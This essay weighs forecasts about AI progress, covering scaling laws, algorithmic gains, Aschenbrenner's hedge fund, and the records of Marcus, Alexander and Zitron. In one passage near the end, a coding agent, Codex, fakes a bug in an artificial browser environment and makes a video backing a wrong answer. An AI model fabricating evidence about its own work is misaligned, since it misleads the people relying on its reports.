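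A chart of loss against computing power would help settle the matter, and Raschka wrote that he would still love to see one. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates instead. The 2020 law relates loss to computing power, so OpenAI's chart can show that loss kept falling, but not whether it fell as the law predicted.

### Did better prediction bring general ability?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can keep enlarging it and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself, because skills help with prediction. For example, a model predicting the next digit in a worked sum will do better if it can add.

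Many researchers at the time expected larger models to write more fluently without learning to reason, and thought each new ability would need its own design. The scaling hypothesis implied a different forecast of what would happen if a developer changed little except a model's size.

We can check this by comparing models within families, each built by one developer in nearly the same way. The table gives the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the smallest and largest models in four families, with their sizes in billions of parameters.

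| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 7 billion: 91 | 65 billion: 109 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7 billion: 94 | 70 billion: 114 |
| Falcon (2023) | 7 billion: 90 | 180 billion: 111 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8 billion: 115 | 405 billion: 128 |

The larger model scores higher every time, on an index that covers many kinds of task. That is good evidence for Branwen's claim, since the small and large models in a family share most of their methods. The size of the gain is less clear. LLaMA's score rose by about 5.5 points with each doubling in size and Llama 3.1's by only 2.2, but the smallest models' scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges extend more than 20 points below each of those scores and about 6 to 10 points above.

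Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Hardly anyone forecast this, but it surprised believers in scale far less than it surprised people who thought present methods were near their limits. Still, Branwen's claim about size doesn't deserve all the credit. GPT-6 Astra differs from the models of 2020 in almost every way, and people who expected rapid progress from better training methods would have been no more surprised than the believers in scale.

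### Is scale enough?

The simple version of the scaling hypothesis implies that a developer who makes pretraining runs large enough needs no other important advance. Many people took this view seriously, and companies spent a great deal of money on it. The rival view was that developers would also have to find new ways of training. Even Nando de Freitas, who declared in 2022 that the game was over, did not mean that size alone was enough. His post listed more efficient computation, better memory and new kinds of data among the problems still to solve.

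OpenAI ran something close to a direct test. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, after a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4's. For its reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI instead started with a model whose loss was about the same as GPT-4o's and applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The table gives figures from Anthropic, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

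| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other models but scored 12 points below o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so the extra scale added some ability, but reinforcement learning on a smaller model added more than twice as much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses.

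Progress across the industry sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

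The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. He suspects that each company got one large boost when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. A one-off boost from a new method fits poorly with the claim that size alone drives progress.

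Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the recent gain came from outside pretraining, using reasoning models with published weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. So about half of the progress would have happened even if nobody had improved at predicting text. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

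The claim that scale alone suffices has therefore failed in its original form. Its defenders can reply that reinforcement learning also runs on computing power, so OpenAI was still scaling, but scaling something else. Pachocki regards most other methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict. On this view, GPT-4o already had much of o3's ability, and reinforcement learning taught the model to use it.

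This has some merit, since nobody has produced a model like o3 by applying reinforcement learning to a tiny model. But if any method that uses computing power counts as scaling, almost any progress will confirm the hypothesis. This looser version deserves credit of its own only if its supporters use it to make forecasts. Pachocki has begun to do this by predicting that further transformative abilities will arrive as the loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70. The range is precise, though people could still disagree about which abilities are "transformative".

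Such forecasts are difficult. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss and ability diverged again in 2026, in the opposite direction, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two ability indexes stayed on their old trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, meaning longer written working before the answer.

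### Better algorithms as a rival explanation

AI models can improve through more computing power or through better *algorithms*, here meaning any improvement in the training procedure, network design or choice of data. If most of the progress came from algorithms, then someone who forecast rapid progress because they expected ever larger training runs was right for the wrong reason.

Kaplan's December post gives this explanation considerable support. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-4, three years earlier, took around 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates, so these models used at most about five times as much computing power. By the 2020 formula, five times the computing power cuts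 the loss by only 8 per cent.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes it more striking. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" models may not include the largest. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have taken more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses a statistical method to place models and benchmarks on one scale, so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates that algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to reach a given score about sixfold each year.

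Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Multiplying that growth by the yearly gain from better algorithms gives a combined gain of about 27 times, equivalent to training with 27 times as much computing power on the old algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 54 per cent of that gain and computing power for 46. Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms' share has since grown, at least for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

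### Why the two are hard to separate

Some algorithms help mainly when training runs are large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts of which only a few work on each token. In his invented numbers, this design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in small training runs but 4 in large ones. Someone who measures its benefit in a large run will credit the algorithm with a gain that also depended on the computing power.

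In Davidson's example, a company trains its best model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, then trains a new one in 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company concludes that its algorithms became 3.3 times as efficient. But if it used the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the result might match what the old algorithms could do with 2.5 × 10^25, which would make the new algorithms only 2.5 times as efficient.

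The total improvement is a factor of 10 in either case. If we credit computing power first, it contributes a factor of 3 and algorithms contribute 3.3. If we credit algorithms first, they contribute 2.5 and computing power contributes 4. Neither order is the correct one, because each improvement makes the other more effective. People who argue about whether scale or algorithms caused AI's progress may therefore agree on every measurement and still credit each with a different share of it.

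Davidson guesses that this effect is small in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. He asks them to publish the comparison with computing power held at the old level.

### Does computing power produce the algorithms?

Believers in scale also reply that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. If algorithmic progress is a product of computing power, it may not be a rival explanation. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

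A debate about Anthropic's speed shows how much this can matter. METR estimated that the company's research has accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get more done also has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which the rate of progress depends on both:

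progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. If it rises fourfold while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1, because many ideas have to wait to be tested. If computing power also rises fourfold, progress speeds up by a factor of 4. When Tadepalli allows for extra computing power, the share of the acceleration due to AI falls from 80 per cent to less than 50.

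This is a strong argument that computing power matters, but the claim people made in 2020 was that larger training runs would bring progress. Computing power could be indispensable for discovering algorithms even if making models larger had stopped improving them, just as a drug company with more laboratories will probably find more drugs even if larger doses don't cure more patients. Someone who forecast progress from larger training runs should therefore not get full credit for progress that came from more experiments.

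We could test the reply by comparing research teams of equal size and skill that have different amounts of computing power for experiments. By Tadepalli's equation, a team with half the computing power should progress about 27 per cent more slowly. If good ideas are the main constraint, the difference should be much smaller. Companies already move computing power between teams, so they may have the data. But if a company gives the most computing power to its most promising teams, those teams would progress faster even if the extra computing power did nothing. Allocating it at random would avoid that problem.

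Two further comparisons would show what larger training runs do on their own. Raschka's chart of loss against computing power would show how closely pretraining follows the power law, and Davidson's test would pair new algorithms with old computing power. If companies published all three results, outsiders could estimate how much of the progress came from larger runs, how much from experiments and how much from researchers' ideas.

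### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, added the gains from removing obstacles that kept models from using their abilities, and concluded that AI might well be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then started a hedge fund with the same name, and admirers took its enormous gains as proof that he was right about AI.

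*After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports figures from a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his investors in November 2026. The fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year through September, which implies that it had grown to about 5.4 times its January value by the end of June.

| Date | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2026 |
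|---|---|
| End of June | $539 |
| End of July | $178 |
| End of September | $188.50 |

The fund lost 67 per cent in July alone and came close to collapse after its bets on AI shares, made partly with borrowed money, went wrong. It sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting that a share will fall).

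Borrowing explains how one thesis could produce both results. Suppose a fund borrows $2 for every $1 of its own and buys $3 worth of shares. If the shares rise by 50 per cent, the fund's own money grows by 150 per cent, before interest. If they fall by 22 per cent, it loses two thirds of its money, and a fall of one third wipes it out. An investor with the same beliefs about AI who bought the same shares without borrowing would lose only 22 per cent in the first fall and a third in the second.

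Nothing comparably bad came out about the technology in July, either. If lenders had forced the fund to close that month, many people would have called Aschenbrenner's thesis discredited, but the closure wouldn't have made it any less probable. The fund's gains are weak evidence too. AI shares can soar because AI is on its way to superintelligence, or because it is merely useful and investors are excited, so the Bayes factor between those two views is not far from 1. We also hear more about a fund that quintuples in six months than about the many concentrated bets that fail.

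The fund's results are some evidence that Aschenbrenner judges markets well. He saw that investors were undervaluing companies that would profit from the AI boom, or at least that they would soon pay more for them. But the fund also nearly collapsed, which he could have avoided by borrowing less, and he says he is now hiring an experienced chief risk officer.

Even a correct view of AI does not determine which shares to buy. In the November letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", bets on Anthropic and on robots, and expects Nvidia to lose value. Others who agree with his superintelligence forecast own Nvidia shares because they expect demand for its chips to keep growing. If Nvidia's shares fall, he will have made the better investment, but neither side will know yet whether the forecast for 2028 is right.

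## Have the AI sceptics' forecasts come true?

A fall in AI shares does not by itself confirm the sceptics' view, just as Aschenbrenner's losses did not refute his view of AI. The sceptics have made at least four separate claims, with very different results so far.

| Sceptical claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs alone will not produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) | Holding up. The biggest gains also needed other training methods |
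| Language models will stay unreliable | True so far, although they make fewer mistakes and people trust them with more |
| Language models cannot really reason | False on any definition that a test could check |
| The business built on them is unsound | Undecided. Revenue grew much faster than sceptics expected, but profits are rare |

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the others.

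### The essay about the wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that giving existing language models more data and computing power would not lead to AGI, and that the scaling laws were generalisations from experience, not laws of physics. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, an approach called *neurosymbolic AI*.

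Marcus recalled in Fortune how people reacted to his claim that AI was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, replied that it was not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." In June 2024, Elon Musk was still sharing a meme that mocked the claim.

The essay's title was broader than its argument. *Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers, and it includes the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. Nearly every major advance in AI since 2022 has come from deep learning, so the title was badly wrong.

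The narrower claim about pure scaling did much better, although it came early. OpenAI had GPT-4 working by August 2022, and it was a huge improvement on GPT-3. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, from early 2025, Marcus admits that one more great advance followed his essay, and says he had been agnostic about how many were left. Because he hadn't committed to a number, GPT-4 didn't prove him wrong, but he also gets little credit for the timing of the slowdown in progress from pretraining.

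### Scott Alexander's objection

Later in 2022, Marcus and Scott Alexander argued about what the mistakes of language models show. Alexander had predicted that developers would soon fix many flaws in the image generator DALL-E. As evidence, he cited Marcus's published lists of GPT-2's mistakes, most of which GPT-3 no longer made.

Marcus replied that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but still had no "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same design and more data, he and his colleague Ernest Davis would need only a day to find many failures in its reasoning about physics, time and causes.

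On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to succeed. The result could not have distinguished their views, since both gave success a high probability.

Alexander's main objection was that the failures of small models are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. The equivalent figure for the human brain is 100 trillion, by an estimate he called irresponsible. GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller than the brain, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller, reasoned noticeably better. People who believed in scaling expected these results as much as people who doubted it, so the results barely favoured either view (a Bayes factor close to 1).

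He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73 per cent right, and GPT-3 got 63 per cent. He argued that if wrong answers prove a system has no model of the world, they prove the same about the child. One child is a tiny sample, but a single reasoner who makes such mistakes is enough for his argument.

Unlike Marcus, Alexander attached probabilities to his forecasts.

| Alexander's forecast in 2022 | Probability |
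|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep learning language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% |
| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| The first system that most people accept as AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| The same, and nobody will have deliberately added neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind | 66% |
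| The same, and it will need no other fundamental change either | 40% |

Marcus's remark about "one more huge advance" seems to settle the first forecast in Alexander's favour. The third and fourth show how much the two men agreed, because Alexander gave a 24 per cent chance that AGI would come from deep learning with symbolic parts added and described himself as close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough.

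Marcus later responded by pointing to the same kinds of mistakes in newer systems. In early 2025 he cited a tariff report for which Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that investigates questions online, had apparently made up numbers. But he also conceded that in his 2022 essay he had not anticipated how well such a tool might work.

Both men's forecasts came true, since the particular mistakes went away and the general kind remained. The open question was whether mistakes would become as rare as a careful person's. Finding another mistake can't answer that, because it shows only that the rate is above zero.

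### Two years of vindication

Marcus has often claimed vindication since late 2024, when several industry figures began to say that pretraining was giving diminishing returns. In April 2025, he cited the disappointing release of Meta's Llama 4 in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (Marcus, 2025). GPT-5 disappointed many people that August, and Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash was validating what Marcus had said for years. In December, Marcus wrote of scaling, "I said it would never work. It didn't," in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*.

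The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 supports Marcus against anyone who thought that making models bigger was enough. But many engineers expected progress to come from new ways of training neural networks, and their view explains the progress in 2025 at least as well as his does. Marcus counts reasoning models in his favour because they needed techniques beyond pure scaling. He even calls DeepSeek's R1 partly neurosymbolic, because its developers used explicit rules to check some of its answers during training. But the model that answers users' questions is still a neural network.

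December 2025 was also a bad time to declare scaling dead, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply about two months later. Better algorithms may explain much of that fall, but pretraining was still producing gains.

### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus's most testable forecasts are in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which he sorted into 17 high-confidence, six medium-confidence and two low-confidence predictions. At the end of the year he reported that 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions had come true.

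This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 17 predictions were safe. He forecast that copyright lawsuits would continue, that America would have little regulation of generative AI, and that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce. One reader pointed out that even 5 per cent would be enormous for a single year. If a typical well-informed person had given each prediction a 95 per cent chance, they would have expected about 16 to come true.

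A few of the predictions contradicted what other people expected. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus said it would not. Marcus also forecast that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would attract endless hype but be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that agents would bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. If enthusiasts put the chance that agents would remain unreliable at 30 per cent and Marcus put it at 90, this forecast favours him by a factor of 3, which is more than most of the safe predictions do together.

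Marcus made an exception for narrow uses without saying how narrow they had to be, and this turned out to matter. Fowler's *November Inflection* describes how coding agents suddenly began to solve much harder problems in November 2025, and quotes a programmer with almost four decades of experience who wrote his last line of code by hand that year. Programming has become one of the main things people pay AI companies for, though a defender of the forecast can still call it a narrow use.

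Marcus is franker in his reviews of his own forecasts than in his headlines. In the 2025 list he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He also said that his forecast of 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment was overstated, and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared.

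His forecasts for 2026 included no AGI that year or the next, home robots that would be "all demo and very little product", and AI becoming an election issue in the midterms. He expected a lower score this time because he thought the field had become more open-minded.

### Do coding agents vindicate hybrid systems?

Marcus considers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the most important confirmation of his own programme. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that it "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic, and called this a "massive vindication" for himself. He argues that ordinary program code is symbolic, so a language model that writes and runs code uses a symbolic system for part of the work.

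Sceptics who stress reliability had good reason to expect that tools for checking a model's work would help. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, which corrects many of the mistakes a language model makes when it writes code in one attempt.

The claim that hybrids explain the improvement is harder to defend. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, nine months before the jump that Fowler describes, and the main change in November was the model, Opus 4.5. If the surrounding software had caused most of the improvement, an older model with the same software should have done nearly as well.

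The Mathematical Olympiad offers a cleaner comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, both of which Marcus counts as neurosymbolic. A year later it improved to gold-medal standard without a symbolic proof system, using a model that, like OpenAI's gold-medal model, worked through the problems in ordinary language.

Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI is also too broad. It would include a network that calls a calculator and almost any useful software built around a language model. Nearly any progress will confirm a claim this loose, as with the version of the scaling hypothesis that counts every use of computing power as scaling. Marcus himself qualifies his claim in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calling the approach a starting point and "not a panacea".

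### The illusion of thinking

The best-known evidence that language models can't reason is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could control exactly, one step at a time, and used a simulator to check every move.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers gave the puzzles to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and to ordinary versions of the same models.

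The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size, and the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. Giving a model the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these systems had not developed general problem-solving ability.

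Alex Lawsen, a researcher who listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but it made three objections worth considering:

- The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions exceeded the length of answer they could give.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Apple counted the models as failing.
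- When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they succeeded.

The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The first is weaker, because the models were already failing at ten discs. That puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, which is well within the leading models' limits.

A simpler explanation is that small mistakes add up. A model could understand the method perfectly and still fail long problems if it slips on one move in a thousand and a single slip ruins the solution.

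| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

This imaginary model would also seem to collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. A person copying out 32,767 moves by hand would probably fail too, and nobody would conclude that the person couldn't reason. The calculation doesn't explain everything Apple found, such as the very early mistakes in the river-crossing puzzles. But such a collapse is almost as likely if models reason unreliably as if they don't reason at all, so it mainly supports the claim about reliability.

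Marcus does not keep the two claims separate. In the title of an April 2025 post he wrote that language models "still can't reason", but in the text he wrote that they "still don't reason reliably". As evidence he quoted a new study by Mahdavi and colleagues, which found that current models "fall significantly short" on Olympiad problems. That was a fair description in April, but by July two companies had models that won gold medals, so the finding applied to that spring's models, not to language models in general.

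### Mathematics nobody had solved

The results of 2026 were much harder to explain if AI cannot reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s.

The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. The proofs show that no method based on addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

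The answer could not have been in the training data, because nobody had one. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, so the models could not succeed just by sounding convincing. In Mayo's terms this was a severe test, because a system that only imitated the look of reasoning would almost certainly have failed it.

Aaronson also described a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. Its human authors, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

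Few people expected such results by 2026, even among those who thought models could reason. Suppose the chance of a proof of VP ≠ VNP by then was 1 in 100 if models can reason and 1 in 100,000 if they can't. A proof would then be 1,000 times more likely if models can reason, so seeing one would lower someone's confidence that they can't from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but the 1 in 100,000 would have to be much higher for the sceptical claim to remain likely.

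A sceptic could reply that Lean is a symbolic program, so a model that uses it is a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends. That may be a good argument for hybrids, but it doesn't support the claim about reasoning. Lean can reject a false step but can't suggest the right one, and there are far too many possible steps for blind guessing to work.

Another reply is that the models get the same results as reasoning by some other process. Alexander had already considered this in 2022, when he imagined an AI that kills everyone, after which alien archaeologists conclude that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar. If no result could show that a system reasons, the claim that it doesn't reason implies no forecasts, so successful forecasts can't support it.

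### Ed Zitron's record

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, a podcast and a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. Unlike Marcus, he usually doesn't hedge his forecasts. In 2026 Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts about AI.

Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's forecasts without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped items that ChatGPT had misread, unfalsifiable claims, and forecasts that were almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. A Reddit user marked this as a miss, although OpenAI did raise the money. Luu did not score it, because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

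*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more entries from Luu's list, about the coding company Cursor and the date of the crash.

| Zitron's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired | Gemini had 750 million by the end of the year |
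| Cursor would sell at a fire-sale price, and $10 billion was not plausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026 | The Nasdaq set a record in October 2026 |

Luu also examined the reasoning. Zitron based his case against Meta on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most estimates and Meta's own figures showed growth. Another critic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, found that a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. With these mistakes corrected, Anthropic's figures added up.

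Luu thinks Zitron got both the forecasts and the reasons wrong. If OpenAI went bankrupt next year, Zitron would have a famous forecasting success, but it would not support the argument about Facebook's users or the spreadsheet.

Luu expects his review to contain mistakes, and he changed one entry after a reader showed him that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Many of the failed forecasts come from underestimating AI progress and investors' enthusiasm, so Zitron made fewer independent mistakes than the number of failed forecasts. His confidence is harder to excuse, because when a forecaster calls a figure absurd, a company should almost never exceed it by 50%.

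Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. Heer (2026) reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. Heer was not satisfied, because Luu's list of misses runs to November 2025. Zitron has also written that attaching dates to forecasts "isn't super useful", and Luu noticed that he made fewer dated forecasts after that.

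Zitron has done better as a reporter on the industry's finances. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to financial statements that Zitron and the Financial Times had obtained. Those figures are direct evidence about the business, whatever we think of his forecasts.

### Which claims could have failed?

More of Marcus's claims than Zitron's have survived, but that does not show that Marcus is a much better forecaster. Zitron named prices, user numbers and a deadline, so anyone could see when he was wrong. Marcus forecast that hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" AI but gave no error rate, so the forecast would count as correct whether a model made things up in one answer in five or one in five thousand.

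His claim about reliability is nevertheless true of today's systems. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex picked several wrong changes, then made a video that seemed to confirm its latest answer. Luu checked by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Its next answer was correct. Luu still thought Codex had saved him a lot of time, and he began to use such agents more.

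This example supports the sceptics on reliability but counts against them on usefulness. Marcus, however, lists the view that language models have uses among his core beliefs in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025). People pay for unreliable help when checking it takes less effort than doing the work themselves, so errors alone aren't enough to support his forecast that unreliability will limit profits.

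Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, objects to judging critics by forecasts. In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), he argues that critics offer diagnoses, and he recommends pre-GPT-2 essays about the AI industry's beliefs and motives that he thinks remain valid. He is right that someone can describe a company's incentives accurately without forecasting its share price. But a doctor's diagnosis also implies what further tests will show, and a critic who claims to make no forecasts can't take credit when the share price falls.

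### The fall in AI shares

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus claimed credit for his 2023 warnings that AI companies would use similar methods and data, that OpenAI would lose its lead, and that price wars would keep profits low. Much of this happened. OpenAI no longer has a clear lead, and he says that no leading AI company has been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter in which Anthropic benefited from subsidies by Musk.

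Marcus also conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he added that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 per cent since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI the peak of the bubble.

In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) gives share-price losses for the year up to 23 November of 32.7 per cent for Nvidia and 39 per cent for Intel, both chipmakers, 48.1 per cent for Oracle, and 44.8 per cent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Baker, who also gave early warnings about the American housing bubble, thinks AI shares have much further to fall.

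News reports and commentators have suggested several causes.

| Reported cause | Details | Sceptical claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Nvidia had funded many of the companies that bought its chips, and few of them made a profit. Banks and bond investors became reluctant to lend | The business is unsound |
| Interest rates | Rates were rising, which makes borrowing for data centres more expensive | None directly |
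| The midterm elections | Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres | None directly |
| The scandal at Nvidia | Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Baker cites his ties to a possible Chinese spy and sales of advanced chips to Chinese front companies | None directly, though it exposed the financing deals |

None of these causes is a discovery that language models can't reason, or that customers had abandoned them because of their errors. Financing comes closest to Marcus's argument, since Nvidia's customers would not have needed its money if they had been profitable.

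An undated warning also had a good chance of being followed by a fall like this eventually. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). If there is an even chance of such a fall in any year, the chance of at least one in the 39 months after August 2023 was 89 per cent.

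In April 2025, when Nvidia's shares had lost a third of their value since January, Marcus wrote that the bubble "might possibly finally be deflating". The shares recovered, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the country. The latest fall may be different, but that depends on whether prices stay low. On 4 December the Nasdaq stood about 12 per cent below its October record, and it has often recovered from drops of that size.

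To see which claims the fall supports, we can estimate how likely it was if each claim is true and if it is false. The numbers below are rough guesses. We start undecided on each claim and give AI shares a 35 per cent chance of falling this far in 2026.

| Claim | Chance of the fall if true | Chance if false | Bayes factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone will not give AGI | 36% | 34% | 1.1 | 51% |
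| Models stay unreliable | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Models cannot reason | 37% | 33% | 1.1 | 53% |
| The business is unsound | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |

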